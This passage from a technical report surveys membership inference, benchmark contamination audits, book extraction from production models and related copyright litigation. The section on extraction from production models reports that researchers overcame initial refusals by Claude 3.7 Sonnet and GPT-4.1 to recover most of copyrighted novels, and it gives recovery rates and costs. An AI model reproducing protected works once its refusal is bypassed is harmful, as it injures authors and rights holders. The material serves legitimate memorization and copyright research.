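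Copies and quotations of a published text cause a similar error, since an unpublished control has none. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* concludes that a positive score from the model alone is not valid proof for an individual copyright claim. Small changes to a text can also make a test miss that the model trained on it. Duan and colleagues took arXiv passages from the training data and replaced one random token in each. At a threshold that flagged 10% of real non-members, their test with a published reference model flagged only 0.7% of the altered passages. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) also finds that existing tests respond mostly to wording and differences between collections.

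The margin is much larger for passages that a model can reproduce. A 50-token passage of *The Da Vinci Code* with a probability of 0.001 exceeds the threshold set by the later novel, 10⁻²¹, by 18 orders of magnitude. That is a difference of 0.83 in log-probability per token, about 36 times the effect of inserting an arXiv paper once. Differences in style between two novels by the same author are very unlikely to explain such a large gap. Matched controls can therefore support a claim that a model memorized such a passage, which implies that the passage or a near-duplicate was in its training data. Zhang and colleagues' objection still applies when the only evidence is a slightly low loss on one text.

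## Audits for benchmark contamination

A benchmark is easier to audit than a single book because it has hundreds or thousands of items in a published order, with answers that anyone can mark right or wrong. Contamination detectors use these features in different ways, and each tests its own null hypothesis, the claim that the auditor assumes is true until the data contradict it. Comparisons with new or reworded items measure score inflation, while the other designs test only whether the model was trained on the benchmark.

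| Audit | Null hypothesis | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Item order | The model finds the published order no more probable than shuffled orders | Exposure to the file |
| Guided completion | The model completes items no more closely than a model that never saw them | Exposure and extraction |
| Quiz | The model picks out the original wording no more often than by chance | Exposure |
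| New or reworded items | The model is as accurate on published items as on equally hard new ones | Score inflation |
| Items as context | Other items from the benchmark help the model predict an item, as they do for unseen text | Exposure to the benchmark or to similar text |

### The order of the items

The order of the items in a benchmark file is usually arbitrary, so a model that was not trained on the file should not systematically assign that order a higher probability than others. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, turn this into a test with a known false positive rate. They compute the log-probability of the whole file in its published order and in many shuffled orders. If the published order has a higher log-probability than all of 99 shuffles, the p-value is 1/100.

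Very small p-values would require an enormous number of shuffles, so a faster version of the test cuts the file into about 50 pieces and shuffles the items within each piece. For each piece, it subtracts the average log-probability of the shuffled versions from that of the published order. A t-test then checks whether the average difference across pieces is above zero.

To measure the test's power, the researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens that included ten small test sets. The faster version of the test gave p-values between 0.16 and 0.48 for the three sets that appeared once in the training data, and below 10⁻¹⁰ for the seven that appeared ten or more times. In a further experiment, detection became possible at around four copies.

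Oren and colleagues then tested four public models on eight benchmarks. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral 7B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. In 31 tests, at least one p-value that low would appear by chance about 3% of the time, so they treat the result as borderline.

The guarantee fails if the order is not arbitrary, for example because the items are numbered. The test also misses items that were reordered or paraphrased in the training data, and it requires token probabilities.

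### Completions and quizzes

Golchin and Surdeanu proposed two audits that need only the model's text output. In guided completion, the auditor gives the model the start of an item, and GPT-4 judges how closely the continuation matches the original. In the quiz, the auditor gives the model an item alongside reworded copies and asks it to choose the original.

A close completion of a long and unusual item is good evidence of exposure, for the same reason that a long extraction is. But Oren and colleagues point out that guided completion has no guaranteed false positive rate and works only when memorization is strong enough to show in the output. The quiz can detect weaker memories, and the score expected from guessing is known. But a model could pick the original because the reworded copies sound clumsy. An auditor can check for this by giving the model the same quiz on items written after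 its training.

### Published items against new ones

GSM1k is a set of new school arithmetic problems that match the GSM8K benchmark in style and difficulty. Some model families scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, while others showed almost no drop. ConStat also compares scores on a benchmark and a replacement, and uses reference models to correct for differences in difficulty between the two.

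Rewording existing items is cheaper than writing new ones, but it can change their difficulty. On HellaSwag, models known to be clean scored about 21 points lower on paraphrases. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, therefore separate two parts of the gap:

measured gap = effect of exposure + effect of rewording

Auditors can estimate how much rewording alone changes a model's score by rewording private items that no model can have seen. Suppose a model scores 8 points higher on a benchmark's published wording than on a reworded version, and 3 points higher on the original wording of the private items than on their reworded version. The estimated effect of exposure is then 5 points. If the effect of rewording could differ between the two sets by up to 2 points, the estimate becomes 3 to 7 points, before allowing for sampling error.

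Opoku and Banahene audited five open models on GSM8K and a harder set of ARC questions, and found no advantage suggesting that the models had already seen the test items. To test how informative that result was, they fine-tuned four models on the published wording of 100 items, using four random seeds for each model. Accuracy on those items rose by 25 points relative to items left out of the fine-tuning, and accuracy on unseen paraphrases of the same items rose by 19 points.

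An audit that compares the two wordings measures only the 6-point difference and misses about 76% of the inflation (interval 50% to 113%). If the same share applied elsewhere, a measured gap of 5 points would mean about 21 points of inflation. The missed share may be smaller for items that a model saw only in pretraining, since training on reworded MMLU questions did not help the Hubble models with the originals. New problems such as those in GSM1k avoid this weakness because remembering old answers does not help solve them. However, a drop on new problems can also come from heavy training on similar published ones.

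### Other items as context

A few examples usually help a model predict more text of the same kind. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, reason that examples add little if the model has already trained on the dataset, and may even disrupt its memory of an item. Their test, CoDeC, works as follows:

1. Compute the average log-probability of an item's tokens.
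2. Put another item from the same dataset in front of it and compute the average again.
3. Repeat this for every item. The score is the share of items whose log-probability fell.

If the extra example lowers the log-probability of 870 items out of 1,000, the score is 87%. Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as a warning. Most unseen datasets score below 20%, but some reach 60%, so they also recommend comparing several models on the same dataset.

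Across 13 models with known training data, CoDeC distinguished training datasets from unseen ones with an AUC of 0.999, compared with 0.757 for the loss test. However, all the unseen datasets dated from after the models' training cutoffs, the same flaw that made membership tests look good on WikiMIA. A fine-tuning experiment gives better evidence, because CoDeC's score rose above 90% every time the researchers trained a model on a dataset. But a model fine-tuned on some MMLU questions also had a high CoDeC score on MMLU questions it had not been trained on. CoDeC therefore measures familiarity with a kind of text, and its developers accept that a high score does not prove that a dataset was in the training data.

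### How often the audits are right

Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three methods on 25 models for which they knew, or had good grounds to believe, which datasets the developers had used. The methods were CoDeC, dataset inference with real held-out items, and a post-hoc version of dataset inference that uses a language model to generate those items. They counted inconclusive CoDeC scores as wrong.

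| Method | Correct outcomes | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset inference | 105 of 144 | 73% |
| Post-hoc dataset inference | 25 of 47 | 53% |
| CoDeC | 71 of 144 | 49% |
| All | 201 of 335 | 60% |

Dataset inference failed mainly when the held-out items differed from the suspect ones. It indicated that all three sizes of OLMo 2 had trained on the training portions of MMLU and of DROP, a reading benchmark, although their developers had used neither. The researchers had used each benchmark's test portion as the held-out set, and the two portions probably differ in difficulty or style. The method also detected contamination in none of the seven medical models, all of which had trained on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions.

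Post-hoc dataset inference failed because benchmarks are small. A generator trained on 2,000 documents wrote such unconvincing text that a classifier could separate it from real text with an AUC of about 0.8 to 0.9, without using the audited model. With a generator trained on far more data, this AUC fell to between 0.51 and 0.57, and the method was right in 23 of 32 cases on the Pile, up from 12. On OLMo 2, it was right in 13 of 15 cases, but always answering "not trained" would have been right in 12.

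CoDeC gave almost the same score to the training and test portions of a dataset. On the Pile, it flagged both portions every time, so it was right half the time. Whether this is a flaw depends partly on how CoDeC is used, since its developers designed it to recognise a kind of text. But it cannot show whether a model's developer trained on GSM8K's training problems, which is normal practice, or on its test problems.

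Zarzecki and colleagues used default settings throughout, so careful tuning might improve these figures. An outside auditor would often have to use the defaults too, because tuning requires models with known training data.

### Reasoning models

Developers often train reasoning models, which write out their steps before answering, by fine-tuning them on worked solutions and then using reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) leaked half the questions from six mathematics and science benchmarks during fine-tuning and tested ten detectors before and after reinforcement learning.

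For a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, the average AUC of a detector that uses a reference model fell from 0.89 to 0.80 after reinforcement learning on clean questions. Simpler detectors, including the loss test, fell close to chance as this training continued.

Much of the inflation remained after reinforcement learning. The contaminated model averaged 45.6% on the six benchmarks, compared with 40.5% for a model that had the same two stages without the leaked questions. Wang and colleagues report a larger remaining gain of 7.1 points, but they compare the contaminated model with a clean one that had not yet had reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is a normal part of training, so this can happen without a developer intending to conceal anything.

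The detectors did even worse when contamination happened at the end of training. The researchers fine-tuned four finished reasoning models on benchmark questions with worked solutions. Average scores rose by 3 to 12 points, but most detectors stayed near an AUC of 0.5. The models had also become more confident on similar questions they had not seen, so the detectors struggled to tell the two apart. Auditors also have only the questions and answers to work with, because developers rarely publish the worked solutions used in training.

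### How many items an audit needs

A detector that finds nothing may simply have had too few items. Shihab and colleagues give a formula for planning an audit. Let α be the fraction of the benchmark that was in the training data, and let e measure how well a score separates seen from unseen items:

e = |average score of seen items − average score of unseen items| / standard deviation of unseen items

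If only a fraction α of the items were seen, the benchmark's average score shifts by αe standard deviations. The standard error of an average over m items is 1/√m standard deviations, so the shift equals αe√m standard errors. A test with a 5% false positive rate requires a result 1.645 standard errors above the clean average. For the test to succeed 80% of the time, the expected shift has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher. The total is about 2.486, which gives

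m ≈ (2.486 / (αe))²

With α = 0.05 and e = 0.5, the audit needs (2.486/0.025)², or about 9,900 items. With α = 0.2 and e = 1, it needs (2.486/0.2)², or about 155. If the scores are normally distributed with equal variance, an e of 0.5 corresponds to an AUC of 0.64, and an e of 1 to an AUC of 0.76. The loss test achieved an AUC of 0.53 on MMLU items that appeared once in the largest Hubble model's training data, which corresponds to an e of only about 0.1. At that e, detecting that 10% of a benchmark had leaked would take about 62,000 items, more than four times as many as MMLU's test set contains.

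Rearranging the formula gives the smallest fraction of leaked items that an audit can reliably detect, 2.486/(e√m). For a benchmark of 1,000 items and e = 0.5, this is 16%. If leaking an item raises the chance of a correct answer by 0.5, as for Text C, a benchmark with 16% of its items leaked would have a score about 8 points too high, and one audit in five would miss the leak. A report of "no evidence of contamination" is informative only if it includes the smallest fraction the audit could reliably have detected.

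The formula assumes that the auditor knows the average score of unseen items. An auditor who has to estimate it from n matched controls should replace m with 1/(1/m + 1/n). With 250 controls, this value stays below 250 however large the benchmark is. For a commercial model, outsiders generally have no suitable controls and cannot estimate e.

Shihab and colleagues report several failures of their method. They tested the formula on small Pythia models and similar ones, in nine settings that had passed their checks. It should have given 80% power but gave between 1% and 74%, and its typical sample size was only 59% of the number of items needed. The separation was very large in these settings, so the formula produced very small sample sizes, for which the bell-curve approximation probably breaks down. Simulating the actual test on calibration data worked better, giving between 79% and 92% power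 in eight of the settings, though it produced no recommendation in the ninth.

A more basic flaw in their first six test settings was that the seen and unseen texts came from different collections. A classifier that didn't use the model could separate them with an AUC of 0.95. The power predictions had been accurate, but they may have reflected differences between the collections. The researchers fixed this by splitting one collection at random and training on half. They also devised a guaranteed lower bound on the exposed fraction, but with 512 items it never rose above zero, so a bound of zero is uninformative at that size.

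In another experiment, a small Pythia model was trained further on four copies of 200 reading-comprehension items. The resulting separation in the loss was 1.01 for exact copies, 0.70 for paraphrases and 0.44 for items with shuffled words. When the model trained only on the answers, the separation was −0.01, no different from zero. An audit based on loss would therefore need about twice as many items to detect paraphrases as exact copies, and it would probably miss a leak of the answers alone.

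### Audits of commercial models

In *Uncovering the Tells*, Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea behind CoDeC to models that return only text, as most commercial models do. They give a model part of a document and check whether it predicts the next token correctly, then repeat this with three similar documents placed before it. If the extra documents mostly turn right predictions into wrong ones, the model was probably trained on the collection they come from.

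The extra documents change the prediction at only about 10% of positions, so checking every token wastes most of the queries. Lau and colleagues check 16 positions per document, chosen from words that the document shares with the extra ones. With 100 documents and two predictions per position, an audit takes at most 3,200 queries. On 11 open models, the audit separated training datasets from unseen ones with an average AUC of 0.95, about the same as CoDeC. The unseen datasets again dated from after the training cutoffs, so the real accuracy may be lower.

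The audit produced no usable result for any of the five commercial models tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 replied as assistants instead of continuing the document, and gave the correct next token at only about 1% of positions. For Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models, datasets that were probably in the training data scored about the same as datasets from 2026. Strong models already predict most ordinary text correctly, so training on extra documents changes few of their predictions. This kind of audit may therefore become less sensitive as models improve.

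### Choosing clean items with a guaranteed error rate

For comparing several models, a set of items that none of them has seen may be more useful than a verdict on the whole benchmark. *Provable Joint Decontamination for Benchmarking Multiple Large Language Models* (Liu, Zeng and Wei, 2026) proposes a way to select such a set while limiting the expected share of contaminated items in it.

The method reverses the conformal test. Its null hypothesis is that an item was in the training data, and its controls are known members. If few members have a membership score as low as the item's, the item gets a low p-value, which is evidence that the model did not train on it. Testing each model separately and keeping the items that pass for all of them does not work, because this can remove clean items faster than contaminated ones. In a simulation with four models, 37% of the items selected this way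 were contaminated, compared with a target of 10%.

Liu and colleagues instead use each item's highest p-value across the models. An item with p-values of 0.01 for one model and 0.40 for another is assigned 0.40, so it passes only if the evidence is strong for both models. This is safe but rejects many clean items. Their method, JECS, therefore estimates the distribution of the highest p-value among contaminated items and uses it to relax the cutoff. In the same simulation, 3.8% of the selected items were contaminated. In a test of 16 fine-tuned versions of Pythia-6.9B on passages from research papers, JECS kept 45% of the clean items at the 10% target, compared with 9% without the adjustment.

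The guarantee holds for large samples and requires known members that resemble the contaminated items. Liu and colleagues suggest taking known members from sources that every developer is likely to have used, such as the published training portions of benchmarks. But those items may have appeared many times in a model's training data, and a leaked test item only once. The leaked item would have a lower membership score than nearly all the known members, and the method would wrongly classify it as clean. The method also tests only for exact membership, so it can miss a reworded or translated item.

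### How SWE-bench Verified lost its value

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from 12 public Python projects. The model receives a description of a real bug or missing feature and must change the code so that hidden tests pass. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after engineers had screened the problems, and it became a standard measure of coding ability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026.

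One reason was faulty tests. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%), which is 16.4% of the benchmark. Some tests required details the description never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and others checked for features it did not request. If none of the 82 problems were solvable from the description alone, a model could score at most 83.6% without contamination, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

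The other reason was contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description did not clearly specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that the project had added this parameter around version 4.1.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem over 15 turns, a more persistent form of guided completion. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. GPT-5 had the answers and could have leaked them in its questions, so a second model checked the strongest cases for hints. OpenAI reports no matching test on problems written after the models' training and no estimate of how much the scores were inflated. The evidence of exposure is still strong, because an exact code comment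 or an unusual line of a fix is hard to guess.

The two faults make each other worse. When a test requires a function name that the task doesn't state, a model that has seen the original fix can pass, while a model that is better at programming but hasn't seen the fix will fail. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which tracks models' results on the benchmark, now labels it "Flawed".

In February, OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a temporary replacement. The same questioning also found some contamination in SWE-bench Pro, but it was rarer, and no model reproduced a complete fix. For the longer term, the company favours problems that experts write privately, which cost more but are less likely to reach training data.

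## Extraction from production models

OpenAI extracted training text from commercial production models by asking questions that led them to reproduce parts of SWE-bench Verified. Researchers have also tried to extract whole books. Outsiders usually see only these models' output, so they have to compare it with the published text.

### What changes when only the output is visible

Researchers who study an open model often know that a text was in its training data before they test for memorization. With a production model, they must use the same match as evidence both that a passage was in the training data and that they extracted it. The match must therefore be too long to be a coincidence, and the prompt must not supply the text.

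The tester also has less control over a production model. Beam search, which recovered *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Llama 3.1 70B, requires the model's probabilities. A commercial model also tends to reply to a passage instead of continuing it. The developer can change or withdraw the model, so other researchers may be unable to repeat the experiment.

A failed extraction attempt is even weaker evidence against memorization in a production model than in an open one, because developers train production models to refuse requests for protected works, and some also filter the output. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro often returned an empty response with a code for recitation and the title of a book. Such a response suggests that the model had begun to output the book, but a tester who looked only at the text would record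 a failure.

### Whole books from four commercial models

*Extracting books from production language models* tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 in August and September 2025. The researchers gave each model the opening of a book, usually a sentence or two, and asked for a continuation. If the reply roughly matched the book, they kept asking for more without supplying any more of the text. Gemini and Grok complied, but Claude and GPT-4.1 refused at first, which the researchers had to overcome. They tried 13 books, 11 of them under US copyright, and chose mostly books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized heavily.

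Model output that runs to tens of thousands of words will share many short phrases with any novel by chance, so the researchers counted only passages with at least 100 matching words. Their program finds runs of identical words that appear in the same order in the book and the output. It joins runs separated by no more than two words and discards any result shorter than 20 words. It then joins what remains across gaps of up to ten words and discards anything shorter than 100 words.

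Suppose a model reproduces 60 words of a novel, changes the next four and then reproduces 55 more. The program joins the two runs and counts 115 words. If the model had changed 15 words instead of four, the program would not join the runs, and neither would be long enough to count. The share of the book recovered is the counted words divided by the length of the book. The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were as follows.

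| Model | Refused at first | Share of book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | yes | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | no | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | no | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | yes | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Claude also output at least 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Most of the other attempts recovered 10% of a book or less, but even the 4.0% from GPT-4.1 is about 3,200 words. By comparison, the longest string Nasr and colleagues extracted from ChatGPT in 2023 had just over 4,000 characters, or roughly 700 words.

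The researchers chose settings for each model that recovered as much text as possible, and they mostly report the best single run, so the table does not rank the models by how much they memorized. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. The researchers recovered more text from GPT-4.1 in a more intensive attempt that used more of each book's own text. The 4.0% therefore depends at least as much on where the refusals began as on what GPT-4.1 had memorized.

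The control was *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, a novel the models almost certainly had not seen, since it was published in July 2025, after all four training cutoffs. No model continued its opening closely enough for the experiment to proceed. One book cannot establish a false positive rate, and this one never reached the matching step, so the main protection against false positives is the 100-word minimum. The models also failed to continue *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel in Books3 that they probably trained on, so the procedure did not distinguish it from the control.

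Output that did not count as extraction could still resemble the book. When asked to continue *A Game of Thrones*, GPT-4.1 wrote scenes with the same characters and similar events, but no passage met the 100-word minimum. The researchers did not measure this kind of copying, which CopyBench was built to test.

### Reproduction in ordinary use

These experiments show what a determined user can obtain. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) studied what models reproduce when users are not trying to extract anything. They gave chat models everyday tasks, such as writing a letter or a tutorial, and searched for the output in a large collection of web text. For some kinds of task, up to 15% of the output consisted of snippets of at least 50 characters that also appeared online. In the worst cases, the entire response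 could be found online.

Some snippets this short must be stock phrases. But text that people wrote for the same tasks overlapped much less with the web, which suggests that stock phrases do not explain all of the models' overlap.

Liu and colleagues later measured extraction of book text. They gave GPT-4o detailed summaries of excerpts from 81 books and asked it to write passages in the style of particular authors. Without fine-tuning, the model never reproduced more than 26 consecutive words.

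*Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), filed in the copyright litigation against OpenAI, argues for judging outputs "under realistic conditions", but it is not obvious which conditions are realistic. Liu and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to expand summaries into prose reproduced much more memorized text. Developers sell fine-tuning as a service, and expanding summaries is a plausible task for a commercial writing assistant.

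### The dispute over five-word matches

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.1. They divided each test book into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and had GPT-4o summarize every excerpt. They asked each fine-tuned model 100 times to write each excerpt from its summary. None of the test books were in the fine-tuning data. For 30 of them, the researchers had fine-tuned on other books by the same author, and for the other 51 only on books by Haruki Murakami. They report that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book.

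That figure is the share of the book's words that belong to a passage of at least five consecutive words found in any of the outputs. To exclude text copied from the prompt, the program removes any part of a match that shares five consecutive words with the prompt.

Short matches can add up to high coverage. An invented example is the 20-word sentence "She closed the door behind her and walked down to the harbour, where the boats were waiting in the rain."

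| Output | Words that match |
|---|---|
| "He heard his aunt close the door behind her and sighed." | the door behind her and |
| "They left the car and walked down to the harbour at noon." | and walked down to the harbour |
| "At dawn the boats were waiting in the bay." | the boats were waiting in the |

Together, the three outputs cover 16 of the sentence's 20 words, or 80%. None shares more than six consecutive words with it, and anyone could have written all three without reading it.

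Repeated attempts raise coverage further. If a word has a 1% chance of falling inside a match in one output, 100 independent outputs have a 63% chance of covering it. The program also compares every output with the whole book. At 100 outputs per excerpt, a book with 300 excerpts gets 30,000 outputs, which contain about 100 times as much text as the book.

Cooper (2026), who co-wrote the study of the four commercial models, calls this measurement invalid in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*. Cooper objects that five words is far below the usual minimum of about 37. He also objects to the prompts, because each summary is about half as long as its excerpt, follows the same order and contains names and short phrases from it. If a summary of the invented sentence mentioned "boats waiting in the rain", a model could easily write the third output.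 The program would still count the match, because the prompt does not contain five consecutive words of the match.

Third, Cooper objects that Liu and colleagues did not run the whole procedure on books published after the models were trained, the kind of control that Cooper and colleagues used for *The Da Vinci Code*.

He accepts the long matches, the longest of which has about 460 words, as real extraction. He and other researchers had already used fine-tuning to extract parts of *New York Times* articles from ChatGPT, and he finds it plausible that the method could reveal far more. He disagrees mainly about the coverage figure and what it implies. Two books with nearly the same coverage show why the figure is hard to interpret.

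| Book and model | Coverage | Longest match in one output | Matches of more than 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Love Hypothesis*, GPT-4o | 43.0% | 17 words | 0 |
| *Slouching Towards Bethlehem*, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 400 words | 147 |

The second result is strong evidence of memorization, but the first could come largely from common phrases and the prompt. Cooper counted 24 of 243 book-model combinations with coverage between 20% and 51% and no match longer than 20 words.

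### What the controls establish

Cooper complained that the paper did not report how long the matches were. The current version reports these lengths and assigns each covered word to the longest match that includes it.

| | Fine-tuned on the same author | Fine-tuned on Murakami, tested on other authors |
|---|---|---|
| Average coverage | 35.2% | 48.5% |
| Share of it from matches of 5–9 words | 89.8% | 76.6% |
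| 10–19 words | 6.7% | 11.7% |
| 20–49 words | 1.8% | 6.1% |
| 50 words or more | 1.7% | 5.6% |

Matches of at least 50 words therefore cover roughly 0.6% of an average book in the first group and 2.7% in the second. This supports Cooper's view that coverage greatly overstates how much text we can safely call extracted. But some books are far above these averages. GPT-4o's coverage of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* was 91.9%, and matches of more than 50 words alone covered 68.9% of the book.

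In the current version, Liu and colleagues also estimate how much coverage arises by chance. They compared each of 30 books with the fine-tuned models' outputs for unrelated books and found an average coverage of 11.1%. Common phrases alone therefore cannot explain averages of 35% and 49%. However, the prompts for those outputs summarized a different book, so this control does not measure how many matches came from the prompt.

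Another analysis compared the summary in each prompt with its excerpt, across 73,170 combinations of excerpt and model. Their similarity had almost no correlation with the length of the longest match (below 0.1 on every measure), which is some evidence that leaked wording does not drive the long matches. The evidence is weaker for the short matches, which make up most of the coverage, and the comparison included no prompts without a detailed summary. Using books published after training would test both explanations at once.

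An experiment with *The Handmaid's Tale* varied the fine-tuning data instead. The table shows the results for GPT-4o.

| Fine-tuning data | Coverage | Longest match in one output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3% | 18 words |
| Machine-written stories | 19.4% | 18 words |
| Murakami's books | 72.3% | 425 words |

In their ICML abstract, Liu and colleagues describe the result of fine-tuning on machine-written stories as "near-zero extraction". Cooper replies that 19.4% cannot be near zero in a control and also count as a fifth of a book in the main results. The longest match avoids this problem for GPT-4o, since it did not change after this fine-tuning. For the other two models it was 64 and 90 words, so even fine-tuning on machine-written stories seems to have made them output some memorized text.

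Cooper suggests that fine-tuning on real novels may also make a model better at turning a summary into novel-like prose, which would raise coverage without any memorization. That could explain many five-word matches, but not a 425-word match. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels worked about as well as using Murakami's. Liu and colleagues conclude that training on text the model has seen before makes other memorized text easier to retrieve.

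Further evidence comes from Llama 3.1 405B, whose developer released versions from before and after it was trained to follow instructions. Coverage reached 92.0% in the earlier version and was between 10.5% and 24.5% in the later one. Fine-tuning the later version on Murakami raised its coverage to between 49.7% and 80.3%. Five-word matches inflate all these figures, but the recovery suggests that the instruction training had mostly hidden the memorized text without removing it.

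Tracing a book to its source in a production model's training data is harder. Liu and colleagues took the 50 longest matches from each book and searched for them in two collections of web text totaling more than 8 trillion tokens. About 90% of the matches longer than 150 words were in neither collection. However, 80 of the 81 books appear in Books3 or in Library Genesis, another pirated collection. The researchers consider this strong circumstantial evidence that some of the models were trained on complete pirated copies.

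When the search ignored capitals and punctuation, it found all but about 13% of the long matches, so most of the passages were on the web in slightly different form. A long match is good evidence that the passage was in the training data, but it does not show which copy the developer used.

Coverage of individual books also correlated at 0.90 or more between the three models. Liu and colleagues attribute this to shared training data. Some of the correlation could instead come from the books and prompts, since a book full of common phrases would have high coverage in any model, and all three models received the same summaries.

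### What an extraction costs

Some production models output a book much more easily than others, so a claim of extraction is incomplete unless it reports the effort involved. This effort includes the number of attempts, the price, any fine-tuning or refusals the tester had to overcome, and how much of the book the prompts supplied. In *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) expect US courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if extracting the work is straightforward.

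By that standard, the two book studies provide very different evidence. Recovering 76.8% of the *Harry Potter* novel from Gemini required the novel's opening words and cost $2.44. Cooper estimates that generating the GPT-4o outputs for *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* cost between $11,500 and $14,400, or about $140 to $180 per book. The user would also need the book itself to write the summaries, find the matching fragments and put them in order.

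Liu and colleagues nevertheless suggest that such outputs could substitute for the originals, and ask why anyone would comply with a paywall if an AI system can deliver the content. Authors Alliance quoted this argument in May 2026. Cooper, who published his criticism after people considering lawsuits asked him about the paper, answers that buying the book is much cheaper and provides the whole text in order.

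That answer is convincing for a whole book, but less so for a single passage. Cooper's estimate covers 100 attempts at every excerpt of every book. At the same prices, 100 attempts at one 400-word excerpt would cost about a dollar once someone has paid for the fine-tuning, which he estimates at around $300. The user would still need a detailed summary of the passage, and nobody has measured how well the method works when the summary is written by someone who has not read the passage.

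## Memorization evidence before courts and regulators

The effort needed to extract training data from a model matters in court only if a legal rule makes it relevant. Copyright and privacy disputes raise at least five questions about a model, and a measurement that helps answer one may be irrelevant to another.

| Legal question | Measurements that bear on it | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
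| Was the work used in training? | Developer's records, search of the training data, membership tests | Whether a licence or an exception allowed the use |
| Is the model itself a copy? | Memorization compared with matched controls, effort of extraction | How easy extraction has to be |
| Is an output a copy? | Overlap in wording, events and characters | Whether the law protects what was copied, and who is responsible |
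| Was the market harmed? | Sales, licensing and web traffic, how often ordinary users receive copies | Whether competition from text that copies nothing counts |
| Does the model contain personal data? | Extraction and inference attacks on individual people's records | How small a risk is small enough |

### Was the work used?

A developer's own records are usually better evidence of which works it used than any test of the model. In California, authors sued Anthropic (*Bartz v. Anthropic*) and Meta (*Kadrey v. Meta*), and the companies' records showed that both had downloaded books from pirate libraries. Authors also sued Databricks and its subsidiary MosaicML there, in *In re Mosaic LLM Litigation*. Judge Charles Breyer first dismissed a claim about Databricks' DBRX models. The authors tried again with evidence from discovery, when each side must hand over documents, and Breyer let the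 claim proceed in *Order Denying Motions to Dismiss and Strike* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Databricks Fails to Shake Authors' AI Training Copyright Lawsuit* (2026) reports that he found the evidence sufficient for that early stage.

Discovery does not always establish whether each work was in the training data. A federal court in New York is hearing a group of suits against OpenAI by *The New York Times*, other news publishers and authors. The news publishers' claims cover more than 10.8 million works. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*, OpenAI says the publishers' own experts place only 6.3 million of them in the training data.

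A plaintiff with no records of a model's training can fail to show that its work was used. The Hungarian publisher Like Company sued Google over its Gemini chatbot, and a Budapest court referred four questions to the EU Court of Justice, two of them about training. On November 3, 2026, the court's adviser on the case, Maciej Szpunar, recommended in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* that the court decline to answer those two, partly because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles.

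A reliable membership test would be most useful in a case like this, but Zhang and colleagues argue that an outsider cannot bound the test's false positive rate for one particular text. Gemini's answers about the articles do not help either, because the chatbot can look up a news story while answering.

KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026) reports that Szpunar nonetheless addressed training, which he considers usually lawful under the EU's exception for text and data mining, provided that the developer had lawful access and did not collect text from obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites. Which copy the developer used matters for that condition, but a model's output rarely reveals it. The opinion does not bind the court, and Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* lists the case as still under deliberation.

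### Is the model itself a copy?

If a model is legally a copy of a book, distributing the model may infringe copyright even if no user ever sees a line of the book. Lemley and Cooper note that US courts have not yet decided whether a model contains copies of works it has memorized. The courts have only rejected the broader claim that a model is an unlawful adaptation of everything in its training data. Two European courts have addressed the narrower question.

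On November 11, 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled largely in favour of GEMA, a German society that manages music rights, in its suit against OpenAI over lyrics by nine well-known German writers. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA argued that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of the lyrics word for word in reply to simple questions. The court compared the outputs with the lyrics in the training data and ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex.

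Extraction researchers use the same reasoning when they require a match of 50 tokens. It works well for a long, distinctive lyric, but less well for a short chorus of stock phrases, where a comparison with unseen lyrics would help. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* also cites token probabilities "often close to 100%" for memorized content. However, high probabilities alone do not establish memorization, because a model also assigns them to predictable text.

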